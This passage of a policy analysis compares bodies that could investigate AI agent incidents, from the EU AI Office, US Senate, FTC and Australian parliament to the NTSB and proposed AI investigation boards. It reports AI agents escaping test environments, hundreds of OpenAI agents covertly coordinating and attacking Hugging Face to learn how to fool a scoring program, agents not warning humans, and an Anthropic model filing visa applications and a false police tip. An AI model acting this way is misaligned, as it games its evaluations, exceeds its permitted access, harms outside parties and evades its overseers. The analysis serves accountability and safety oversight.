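Neither reading is clearly right. The broader one fits the purpose of the safety duties better, since a developer can't wait until after release to assess a dangerous model. But the exemption for testing counts against it, and a court may apply that exemption as written.

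The AI Office may be able to avoid the dispute at first. An information request only has to be necessary to assess a developer's compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the European market, so the AI Office can ask how they secure those models, and much of the answer will probably also cover how they secure their tests. The dispute is harder to avoid if the Commission wants to fine a company for the escape itself.

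Corrective measures also suit released models better, because the Commission cannot withdraw a model that is not on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a developer can also say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. He suggests that regulators consider restricting internet access for a developer's models until the developer has fixed the problem. That would address the danger more directly than a recall, but it would also dictate how a company conducts its research, where the Commission's authority is most open to challenge.

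### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, Congress can investigate almost anything it could legislate on. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 10 September. He sent Sam Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face break-in to answer by 1 October, and asked for documents about the incident and OpenAI's internal policies, according to *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026). He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its technical report.

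OpenAI said in a public response that it had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). The response doesn't address Hawley's complaint about what the report left out.

A Senate subcommittee can normally issue a subpoena if the senior member of the other party agrees or a majority votes for it. Unlike a letter from a senator, a subpoena obliges the recipient to answer. It can go to OpenAI, Hugging Face or an evaluation contractor, so it reaches companies that the AI Office can't reach under Article 91. It can also require an engineer to testify.

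Refusing a subpoena can be a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, but the Senate has to refer the case and the Justice Department has to decide to prosecute. The Senate can instead ask a federal court to order compliance, which takes time. If the chair leading an inquiry is replaced, the successor can drop it. On the same day as Hawley's letter, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the risks of its models. As a member of the minority party, he could not issue a subpoena on his own, so OpenAI was free to decline.

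Congress can ask why an incident happened, and Hawley's questions cover the steps OpenAI took in response. But Congress has no duty to find the cause, and a subcommittee on disaster management does not normally employ people who can analyse an agent's logs.

The FTC, which is also looking into the Hugging Face break-in, has staff for long investigations. It enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and it needs only a reason to suspect one to open a case. It can then issue a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents, written answers or testimony. If the recipient refuses, the FTC asks a federal court to enforce the demand, and defying the court's order is contempt.

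The ban on unfair or deceptive practices fits some AI incidents better than others. If a developer promised its customers that it kept dangerous tests isolated and knew that it didn't, the promise may have been deceptive. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Employees might count as consumers injured in this way if an agent copied their salary records. The case for unfairness would be weak if a break-in exposed nobody's data.

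The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It typically obtains an order governing the company's future conduct, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Such an order could require an AI developer to undergo years of outside security audits, which might improve safety more than a fine would.

Another of the FTC's powers comes closer to a safety investigation. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it require companies to file special reports about their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The FTC could ask all large developers how they isolate their tests, then publish what it learned, without trade secrets. But the FTC doesn't have to do such a study, and companies would have reason to answer cautiously because it can use their answers in a later enforcement case.

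### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House Accord

President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate his administration's policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations.

Within weeks the Force was making demands of developers. After Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications and false police tip, the Force stated that notifying those affected and repairing the harm was a national security duty. It said it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs, according to RMF24, a Polish broadcaster. Clayton demanded that Anthropic be immediately and fully transparent with everyone concerned, including the public, and the statement called for full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement.

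However, the statement named no penalty for a company that didn't comply. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that it was unclear how the Force would monitor compliance. A president can direct federal agencies, but generally needs a statute to impose a duty on a private company. A 2023 Biden administration order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial production for national defence, to require reports from developers of powerful models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

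Clayton's remarks also suggest that the duty does not yet exist. On 17 October he cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The Force would have little reason to consider this if the law already required reporting.

The Force can nevertheless secure cooperation. Clayton said that it had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected and prevent a repeat, and Anthropic told the Force that the activity had stopped. A developer that sells to the government, or fears new regulation, has good reasons to cooperate with the director of national intelligence. But this pressure depends on how much a company needs the administration's goodwill. The company also has no procedural rights and no court in which to contest a demand.

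The White House Accord on Super Intelligence involves even less compulsion. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it in late September. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities through internal controls, set up teams for this purpose, work with outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams.

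According to iDNES.cz, a Czech news site, the companies have since agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have the oversight committee meet by 31 January 2027 and assess whether they are keeping to the Accord. If the auditors get good access, they might notice an open connection in a test environment before an agent does. But each company hires its own auditors, and none of this gives an outsider a right to logs that the company refuses to share.

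### Computer crime without an intruder

When someone breaks into a company's server, the police can investigate without that person's consent. The main American statute against such intrusions is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Prosecutors can subpoena documents and witnesses through a grand jury and obtain search warrants from a judge. They don't need the company's consent either and could subpoena its server logs, although its cooperation makes it much easier to prove what the intrusion cost.

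The statute fits badly for a different reason. As Fischer and Presta explain, it requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer "without authorization" or exceeded the access they had. In the payroll case, the developer's engineers intended the agent to break into a simulated server, but they did not intend it to enter a real company's server and did not know that it could. The agent may have pursued the real server deliberately, but the law cannot charge an agent. A company can be guilty of a crime, but normally only through the acts and intentions of the people who work for it.

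The Act punishes people who recklessly damage a computer only if they accessed it intentionally. On an ordinary reading, an engineer who recklessly left a connection open did not intentionally access the payroll company's server, so this provision would not cover them.

A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the staff had known more about what the agent was doing. Suppose the developer's engineers saw that the agent had entered the payroll company's server and let it continue out of curiosity. They would then know that the access was real and unauthorised, and the prosecutor could argue that they had adopted it as their own. The case would be weaker if they had seen only that the agent had reached the internet. In OpenAI's case, staff knew before the Hugging Face break-in that agents had escaped their limits, but this does not show that they knew the agents would attack Hugging Face.

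Clayton has said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". His statement overstates criminal liability, but a civil court might agree with him, because the victim could sue for negligence without proving that anyone intended the break-in.

A criminal investigation could still uncover a good deal, since prosecutors often have to read people's messages to learn what they intended. But prosecutors may drop the case as soon as they conclude that nobody caused the incident deliberately, while a safety investigator would go on to ask how it happened.

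### The Australian inquiry

Australia's parliament used a more general power. Its committees can normally summon witnesses and order people to produce documents without suspecting anyone of breaking a law. Refusal can be a contempt of parliament. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, a person can be punished with up to six months in prison or a fine of up to A$5,000. A company can be fined up to A$25,000, which is a negligible amount for OpenAI.

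The power is also harder to enforce abroad. A committee in Canberra has no practical way to punish an executive who stays in San Francisco, or to seize logs on a server there. Jason Kwon's appearance and apology on 6 October therefore probably owed more to OpenAI's wish to repair its relations with the Australian government than to fear of a contempt charge.

Evidence from the affected party, Services Australia, was easier to obtain because it is a public agency that answers to parliament. The emails and text messages tabled in parliament include its staff's messages about the breach. If the agent had entered the payroll company's server instead, parliament would have had to summon a private business that had done nothing wrong.

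An inquiry can question both sides in public, which neither the AI Office nor the FTC normally does. But it cannot fine OpenAI for the break-in or order the company to change its tests. It can recommend a law requiring developers to report such incidents, which the government and parliament then decide whether to adopt. Australian police could investigate the break-in, but they would face the same difficulty as American prosecutors, since Australia's federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised.

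### Who can compel evidence, and who must look for causes

Several of these authorities can compel a developer to hand over evidence, but none has a standing legal duty to find out why an incident happened. In the payroll case, each could finish its work without explaining why the test environment shipped with an open route.

| Authority | Can it compel evidence? | What does refusal cost? | Must it look for causes? |
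|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office and Commission | Yes, but under Article 91 only from the model's developer | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No; it assesses compliance and systemic risk |
| US Senate subcommittee | Yes, by subpoena | Prosecution for contempt or a court order, if the Senate pursues it | No, but it may |
| FTC | Yes, by civil investigative demand or an order for a special report | A court order, then contempt; daily penalties can apply to special reports | No; it looks for unfair or deceptive practices, though a study can go wider |
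| US federal prosecutors | Yes, by grand jury subpoena or search warrant | Contempt for defying a subpoena | No; they look for a crime |
| Super Intelligence Force | No known power of its own | No penalty named | No; it coordinates policy and makes recommendations |
| Auditors and committee under the White House Accord | No; access depends on the companies | No legal penalty | No; the committee assesses whether companies keep to the Accord |
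| Australian parliamentary committee | Normally yes, but with little practical force abroad | Up to six months in prison or a small fine | Only if its terms of reference require it |

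## Permanent bodies that investigate accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has had a standing duty to find the causes of American transport accidents since it began work in 1967. The chemical industry has had a similar body since 1998, and cybersecurity had a weaker one from 2022 to 2025. Most proposals for a permanent AI investigator borrow from the NTSB.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

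The U.S. Code requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aircraft accident. With some exceptions, the NTSB must also investigate train accidents that kill someone or cause substantial property damage, serious pipeline accidents and major accidents at sea. It chooses which road accidents to investigate. Until 2024, the law had it choose them "in cooperation with a State". Congress changed the wording so that the NTSB now investigates concurrently with any state inquiry.

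The NTSB must investigate every aircraft accident, but not all in the same depth. It has about 400 employees, and American civil aircraft have more than a thousand accidents a year, most of them in small private planes. The law lets the NTSB ask the Secretary of Transportation to gather the facts of an accident, unless somebody alleges that the government was at fault. The NTSB then uses the Secretary's report to decide the probable cause.

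The NTSB began inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the aviation regulator. Congress separated the NTSB from the department in a 1974 law, reasoning that an investigator who may have to criticise other agencies must be independent of them. The Secretary of Transportation can still take part in an aircraft investigation but not in determining the probable cause.

The president nominates the NTSB's five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three can belong to the same party. By law the president can remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump nevertheless dismissed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued. If the courts did not enforce the limits on dismissal, a president could also remove members of an AI board with the same design for other reasons.

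The NTSB can subpoena witnesses and documents, and a federal court can order a company to comply. Its investigators can enter accident sites and inspect records. Its investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies, except in most marine cases. It must give up that priority to the FBI if the Attorney General notifies it that the accident may have been an intentional crime, but it can continue its own work. An AI board would need a similar rule, because an AI agent that broke into a company might have been following commands planted by a criminal.

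The NTSB does not employ a specialist in every engine and braking system, so under its "party system" it invites the manufacturer, the operator and others with useful knowledge to send technical staff, but not lawyers or insurers. The manufacturer's engineers help examine the wreckage and read the recorders. They can propose conclusions in writing, but the NTSB does the analysis without them, and its members vote on the probable cause. In the payroll case, the developer's engineers would help reconstruct what the agent did, and the board would decide why the agent was able to do it.

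The manufacturer's engineers have a conflict of interest, since their findings may hurt their employer in a lawsuit. The NTSB limits the problem by putting rival parties in the same working group. An airline's engineers, for example, have good reason to challenge an engine maker that blames the airline's maintenance. The payroll company might not have the expertise to challenge an AI developer, so an AI board would need more specialists of its own.

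### How the NTSB continued without Tesla

In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, steered into a damaged crash barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. The NTSB had no duty to investigate a road accident but chose to, and Tesla joined the investigation as a party.

Parties agree not to release information about an investigation without the NTSB's approval. Tesla published statements saying the driver had ignored warnings to keep his hands on the wheel. On 12 April the NTSB announced it had removed Tesla as a party. Tesla said it had withdrawn voluntarily and accused the NTSB of caring more about headlines than safety.

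Tesla lost its place in the working groups, but the NTSB could still demand its records. In February 2020 the NTSB concluded that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and that the driver had not reacted, probably because he was playing a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. It also found that Autopilot did too little to check that drivers were paying attention.

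The NTSB could therefore finish an inquiry after its relations with Tesla broke down, but the wrecked car, the barrier and the driver's phone records all existed outside the company. An AI developer may hold nearly all the evidence about its agent, so a board that excluded the developer would depend much more on its subpoenas.

The NTSB also can't make a company act on its findings. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five replied, but at the February 2020 meeting the NTSB's chair complained that the agency had been waiting 881 days for Tesla's answer.

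### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021 to do for major hacks what the NTSB does for accidents. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the board had 15 members, some of whom worked full-time in the private sector. It belonged to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and had no subpoena power, so companies decided how much to tell it. Congress neither gave the board subpoena power, as DHS wanted, nor made it permanent, as Biden wanted.

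The board completed three reviews. They covered a flaw in Log4j, software used in a great many programs; Lapsus$, a loose group of young hackers; and the 2023 theft of American officials' emails from Microsoft's servers by hackers linked to China.

The Microsoft review, which DHS published in April 2024, shows that a board without subpoena power can still criticize a company. Microsoft cooperated, and the board concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft had also published an explanation of how the hackers probably got a crucial key, which it corrected only after the board had repeatedly asked about it. But Microsoft had a strong reason to cooperate, because the US government is a large customer. A company that sold nothing to the government could have refused with few consequences.

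The board's choice of cases was less impressive. Biden had ordered it to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies used a software company's updates to enter federal agencies' networks. It reviewed the Log4j vulnerability instead because, officials said, others had already studied SolarWinds closely. That may have been a sensible use of its time, but reviewing SolarWinds could also have embarrassed the government.

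In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of all DHS advisory committees, including this board. The board was then reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies, and never published a report on it. Because an executive order had created the board, the administration could dismiss its members without a vote in Congress.

### The Chemical Safety Board

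The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board has strong powers but few staff. Congress created it in 1990, although it did not start work until 1998. The law requires it to investigate accidental chemical releases that cause a death, serious injury or substantial property damage. It can issue subpoenas and enter plants, but it cannot fine anyone.

In the first half of the 2020s, the US Chemical Safety Board had a few dozen employees and a budget of about $14 million a year. Companies reported hundreds of serious releases to it, and it fully investigated only a small share of them despite its legal duty to investigate. For much of 2020 and 2021, only one of its five seats was filled. By 2022 it had a backlog of more than a dozen unfinished investigations, which it cleared over the next two years.

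Its subpoenas could also be slow to enforce. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the rig's owner, Transocean, refused to comply fully with the board's subpoenas and argued that the board had no authority over the accident. A federal appeals court ruled for the board in September 2014, more than four years after the explosion. An AI developer could raise a similar objection if the law establishing a board did not clearly cover models in testing.

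The first Trump administration repeatedly proposed abolishing the board, but Congress kept funding it. The White House proposed abolishing it again in 2025. An agency that Congress created is harder to close than the Cyber Safety Review Board was, but it still depends on a yearly budget.

### Two bills for an AI board

In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a board that closely resembles the NTSB. Its five members would need Senate confirmation and would serve five-year terms, and no more than three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses, and its staff would include engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts.

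Under the bill, the board would work "without assigning legal fault or liability" and independently of regulators' enforcement. According to ExecutiveGov, the board would have to publish its findings and recommendations. It would examine major incidents, near misses, sector-wide weaknesses, and failures of government oversight. Organisations and individuals could report near misses to it voluntarily and anonymously.

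The board's scope might exclude some of these incidents. Johnson describes it as covering hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov describes it more broadly, as covering federal civilian systems and non-federal systems, "particularly those supporting critical infrastructure". On the narrower description, Hugging Face would qualify only if its platform counted as critical infrastructure, which is arguable because the US government lists information technology among its critical sectors. The payroll company would have a weaker claim. The false police tip in Philadelphia would probably fall outside both descriptions, because the agent used a public form and did not hack anything.

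Both accounts also say that the board "would" investigate major incidents, but neither makes clear whether it could decline one. A board with that discretion can avoid a case that would embarrass the president who appointed its members, and its subpoena power doesn't help if it never opens the case.

A House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would instead create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA, the federal agency for civilian cyber defence. Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 18 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Like Markey's board, this one would look for causes and recommend improvements without assigning liability.

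The House bill gives its board discretion, since a majority of members would have to vote to open an investigation. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the board would have to publish its criteria for selecting cases and that Congress would oversee it regularly. Published criteria would let outsiders ask why the board had declined a case that met them. The bill would also set rules on access to information, but neither article mentions subpoenas.

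Placing the board inside CISA would save the cost of a new agency. But CISA helped write the October practices for AI developers, so the board might have to decide whether its parent agency's advice was inadequate. CISA also has fewer people to lend. House Democrats say it has lost nearly 1,000 employees since January 2025, roughly a third of its workforce (MeriTalk, *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*).

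Neither bill was law in early December 2026, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Democrats, who take control of the House in January, promised investigations and new rules for AI companies at a hearing on 2 December. Republicans at the hearing wanted to use existing laws first. One of them, Eric Burlison, warned that a regulation that takes two or three years to write may be out of date when it takes effect. His objection applies less to an investigating board, because a law can require a board to find causes without specifying how developers should build or test their models.

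### Proposals from GovAI, CSET and Utah

GovAI's policy brief of 18 September 2026 covers incident reporting as a whole, and one of its seven recommendations is independent investigation. GovAI would require developers to report both incidents and near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses would require an independent investigation. The other recommendations are to make agents easier to trace, specify which data developers must keep, test safe harbours for early and candid reports, and require developers to plan repairs. Someone would then check that the developers had made the repairs and that the rest of the industry had learned the lessons.

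EU law doesn't currently require an independent external investigation, as GovAI points out. A law that did require one could either create a permanent board or let the developer hire an approved investigator, much as companies hire auditors. Letting developers hire investigators would be quicker to set up, but the investigator would want the developer to hire them again. A permanent board would avoid that problem and could compare incidents at different companies.

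*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) had set out CSET's proposal for a permanent investigative board two years earlier. The board would also make safety recommendations, as part of a system combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. The proposal covers AI in general, so the same board might investigate a biased hiring program and an escaped agent. This wide scope would let it find shared causes, but it would need specialists in many industries.

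Utah could adopt a smaller version. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, which exempts companies from some rules while they try out products under supervision. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework written for the office by Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme at the Aspen Institute. When a generative AI system causes direct harm, state officials, developers and industry experts would look for the root cause together. Companies in the sandbox would sign a pledge to publish the findings.

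A company in Utah's scheme would agree to publication before anything went wrong, in return for exemptions from regulation. This avoids having to seek a developer's agreement just after an incident, when it has the least reason to give it. But a company that breaks its pledge might lose only its exemptions, and a company outside the scheme would have promised nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic could stay outside, since they don't need Utah's permission to test their agents. The party affected by an incident would not have signed the pledge either.

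The table compares the three existing or former boards with the proposals.

| Body or proposal | Must it open a case? | Can it compel evidence? | Independence | Scope | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Yes for every civil aircraft accident and some others; it chooses road accidents | Yes, by subpoena and inspection | Separate agency | Transport accidents | Public reports; the Transportation Secretary must answer its recommendations |
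| Chemical Safety Board | Yes, if a release causes death, serious injury or substantial damage | Yes, by subpoena and inspection | Separate agency | Accidental chemical releases | Public reports; federal regulators must answer its recommendations |
| Cyber Safety Review Board (2022–2025) | No | No | Part of DHS, with some members from industry | Major cyber incidents | Public reports, but nobody had to respond |
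| Markey's bill | Unclear | Yes, by subpoena | Separate board | Major cyber incidents and near misses, mainly in federal systems and critical infrastructure | Public reports and recommendations |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | No; a majority must vote for it | No known subpoena power | Part of CISA | Major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI | Recommendations, with oversight by Congress |
| GovAI's brief | Yes, for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Developers would have to preserve specified data | Independent investigators, not necessarily a permanent board | Advanced AI, including training, testing and internal use | Developers would have to plan repairs, and somebody would check them |
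| CSET's proposal | Yes, for significant incidents | Not a stated part of the recommendation | Independent agency | AI in all sectors | Safety recommendations |
| Utah framework | For incidents within the state's scheme | By the company's agreement | State office working with developers and experts | Harm from generative AI | A pledge to publish the findings |

### Where the comparison with aviation fails

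Aircraft accidents are easy to count. Federal rules define an accident as an event between boarding and leaving the aircraft in which somebody dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. There is rarely any doubt about a crash, but people still disagree in marginal cases. If nobody died, the U.S. Code lets an aircraft's owner appeal an NTSB employee's decision to classify an event as an accident.

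People who count AI incidents disagree much more. Dixon and Frase compared two public collections of AI failures. One, the AI Incident Database, held 547 separate incidents in September 2023. The other held more than 1,100 entries two months earlier, partly because it also included controversies. They used different definitions of harm, so a researcher could not simply combine them. If a board had to investigate every "AI incident", its workload could double depending on the definition its lawyers chose.

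A definition can also exclude the case that inspired the law. The AI Kill Switch Act, a response to the Hugging Face break-in, covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, that break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A board using this definition might have had no authority to investigate the break-in. A better definition would exclude only tests whose effects stayed inside the test environment.

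An aircraft accident is also hard to hide. It leaves wreckage, and air traffic controllers and passengers' families notice that the plane is missing. After an AI incident, the evidence may be a few lines in the developer's logs, and the developer may not know that they matter. Anthropic's models broke into two organisations that noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. So the NTSB can usually expect to hear about a crash, while an AI board would need a reporting duty and some way to check whether developers comply.

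Aviation also has a regulator that can turn the NTSB's recommendations into binding rules, but the United States has no comparable regulator for AI. If a board recommended that developers block internet access during dangerous tests, a developer could ignore it, as Tesla ignored the NTSB's recommendations. Markey's bill would still give other developers, insurers and legislators a reliable account of what went wrong. But a board with only the NTSB's powers would leave a gap, which GovAI addresses by proposing to check whether developers have made repairs.

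Findings about an AI incident may also go out of date sooner than findings about a plane crash. If the NTSB has not finished a report within two years of an accident, it must explain the delay to two committees of Congress. An airliner stays in service for decades, so a report after two years can still prevent many accidents. By then, an AI developer may have retired the model that escaped and rebuilt its test environment. An AI board would therefore need to issue urgent warnings within days or weeks and leave the full explanation for later. The NTSB already works in a similar way, since it usually publishes preliminary facts about a month after a major crash and can make urgent recommendations during an investigation.

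The NTSB's separation from the regulator, its subpoena power and its practice of using the manufacturer's engineers without letting them decide the cause would all still be useful for AI. A duty to investigate every accident would be much harder to copy.

### How a duty could overwhelm a small board

Suppose Congress creates an AI board with 40 investigators and requires it to investigate every escape from a test environment. A thorough inquiry takes four investigators a year, so the board can complete ten a year. If developers report 300 escapes in the first year, most of which harmed nobody, the board will end the year with 290 cases waiting.

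The board could instead comply with the law by dividing its time equally and writing 300 thin reports. Each escape would then get about seven weeks of one investigator's time. That might be enough to check the developer's account of a simple mistake, but not to explain an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents took part.

The figure of 300 is invented but plausible. OpenAI alone notified more than 100 organisations in 2026, and agents in the UK AI Security Institute's test took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. If a law counted each such run as an incident, one laboratory could produce as many incidents in an afternoon as the board has time to investigate.

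A board would have fewer investigations to run if it opened one for each cause instead of one for each event. It could have covered all the break-ins from Irregular's faulty test environments in one inquiry, and would probably have learned more by comparing the four developers than by investigating each separately.

A severity threshold would reduce it further. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, argues against requiring a formal report for every near miss or worrying signal and would leave the less serious ones to voluntary sharing. Its members would have fewer reports to file under such a rule, which is a reason for caution. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

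The threshold for reporting can be lower than the threshold for investigating. A developer can report a near miss in a page, and a clerk can read it in ten minutes. A small board could therefore handle GovAI's proposal for mandatory reporting of near misses, as long as it must investigate only the serious ones.

Suppose that 6 of the 300 escapes are serious, because they harmed someone outside the developer or came from a fault that many developers share. The board must investigate these 6, which takes 24 of its 40 investigators for the year, and can choose which of the other 294 to investigate. Its duty therefore covers the cases where a developer would press hardest for silence. The NTSB works in a similar way: it must investigate aircraft accidents but chooses which road accidents to investigate.

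The threshold has two weaknesses. A developer might describe a serious escape as minor to avoid an inquiry, or it might not know how serious the escape is, as with the Artifactory takeover at OpenAI.

Random selection helps with both. Suppose the board also picks one in ten of the 294 supposedly minor escapes at random, and one investigator spends three months checking each. The 29 checks would take a little over seven investigator-years. That would leave almost nine investigator-years for cases the board chooses itself, enough for two more full inquiries.

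If a developer passed off ten serious escapes as minor, the board would have a 65% chance of drawing at least one of them. The board could also use the checks to judge how well the threshold works. If 3 of the 29 turned out to be serious, it could estimate that about 30 of the 294 were, although with such a small sample the true number could be much lower or higher. It would then have good reason to lower the threshold or ask for more staff. Because the draw is random, neither a developer's lobbyists nor a senator could influence it.

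But a lottery among reports can't find an incident that nobody reported. The board would rarely find one by drawing test runs at random from a developer's logs, either. The three incidents in Anthropic's review involved about six of its 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. To check whether a developer had missed or concealed an incident, a board would need to search every relevant run, as Anthropic did, or make the developer search them and test the results.

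## Obtaining and preserving the evidence

Investigators can search every test run only if the developer still has the records. Nearly all the evidence about an AI incident is computer files, which the developer may routinely delete before anyone outside the company knows there is something to investigate.

### Six kinds of evidence

In the payroll case, an investigator would start with the agent's transcript, which records its commands, the results and its written reasoning. The transcript might show when the agent found the open route and whether it noticed that the payroll company was real. Network and access logs come from other machines, so the investigator can check the transcript against them. The test environment would show where the open route came from.

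The investigator would also want the exact weights of the model, so as to put it in the same situation again and count how often it breaks out. Developers save many versions of a model, known as checkpoints, while training it, and one from a week later may behave differently. Staff messages and testimony would show who saw the first warning, whom they told and why nobody stopped the test.

The times in the table are rough, because each company decides how long to keep its files.

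| Evidence | Who holds it | How quickly it can be lost | What can secure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | Developer | Days to months, when the developer clears out old runs | An Article 91 request, a subpoena or an FTC demand |
| Network and access logs | Developer, affected party and hosting companies | Often weeks or months, when new entries replace old ones | A subpoena or search warrant for all of them; Article 91 only for the developer's |
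| Exact model weights | Developer | Whenever the developer deletes an old checkpoint | An Article 92 evaluation; probably a subpoena or warrant |
| Test environment | Developer or evaluation contractor | Minutes, if the software deletes it after each run | A subpoena or warrant; Article 91 does not reach the contractor |
| Internal messages | Developer | Often one to three months, if the company deletes messages automatically | An Article 91 request, a subpoena or an FTC demand |
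| Staff testimony | Current and former employees | Memories fade within weeks, and people change jobs | A subpoena or an FTC demand; the AI Office's power is unclear |

The payroll developer took nine days to notice the break-in. By then the environment the agent had run in might be gone, although the contractor's template, with the faulty default, would probably survive. Some records exist only if someone arranges for them before an incident. A speaker's abstract that NIST (2026) published for its May workshop recommends that companies set up several, including logs of prompts and a baseline for a model's normal behaviour.

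### Three investigators at OpenAI

The METR and Redwood Research inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows how much of this evidence outsiders can get by agreement. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the inquiry's terms in unusual detail. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data, and valued that use at roughly $400,000.

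OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what their instructions were, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether the agents hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

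The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems for it themselves. They interviewed nine researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether the selection was complete, they took a random sample of the messages that agents had sent one another and found that most of the transcripts of the agents that wrote them were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the selection held about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. When the investigators repeated the check, they could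 trace 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the expanded set.

The extra data changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that some of the agents' own records were unreliable. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the data, but it was not obliged to. If it had stopped supplying data after the second visit, the public would have received a report based on less than a third of the activity, with a warning that important events might be missing.

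### What the inquiry found

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

Because of a flaw in the test, many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. These agents looked for a way to fool the program that scored their answers. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' belief that Hugging Face might hold solutions. The difference matters for prevention because a developer that thinks its agents wanted the answers will hide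 the answers better, while one that blames the impossible tasks will remove those tasks from the test.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. The investigators also searched the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

### What the inquiry could not settle

A Senate inquiry has since taken up the gaps. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Senator Hawley's complaint that the outside investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed. A legal power would have closed some of the gaps, but others did not depend on OpenAI's willingness to cooperate.

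| Gap | Main obstacle | Would a legal power have closed it? |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI's staff and managers knew of the danger | Outside the agreed questions | Yes, through internal messages and testimony |
| Events before 26 June and after 13 July | Outside the agreed period | Mostly, where records survive |
| Whether the agents attacked other targets | Outside the agreed questions | Yes |
| How well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked | Outside the agreed questions | Yes, with enough time |
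| How the main model would behave in new tests | OpenAI had locked the model away | Yes, given a safe place to run it |
| How training produced the behaviour | Outside the agreed questions; also time and skill | Only in part |
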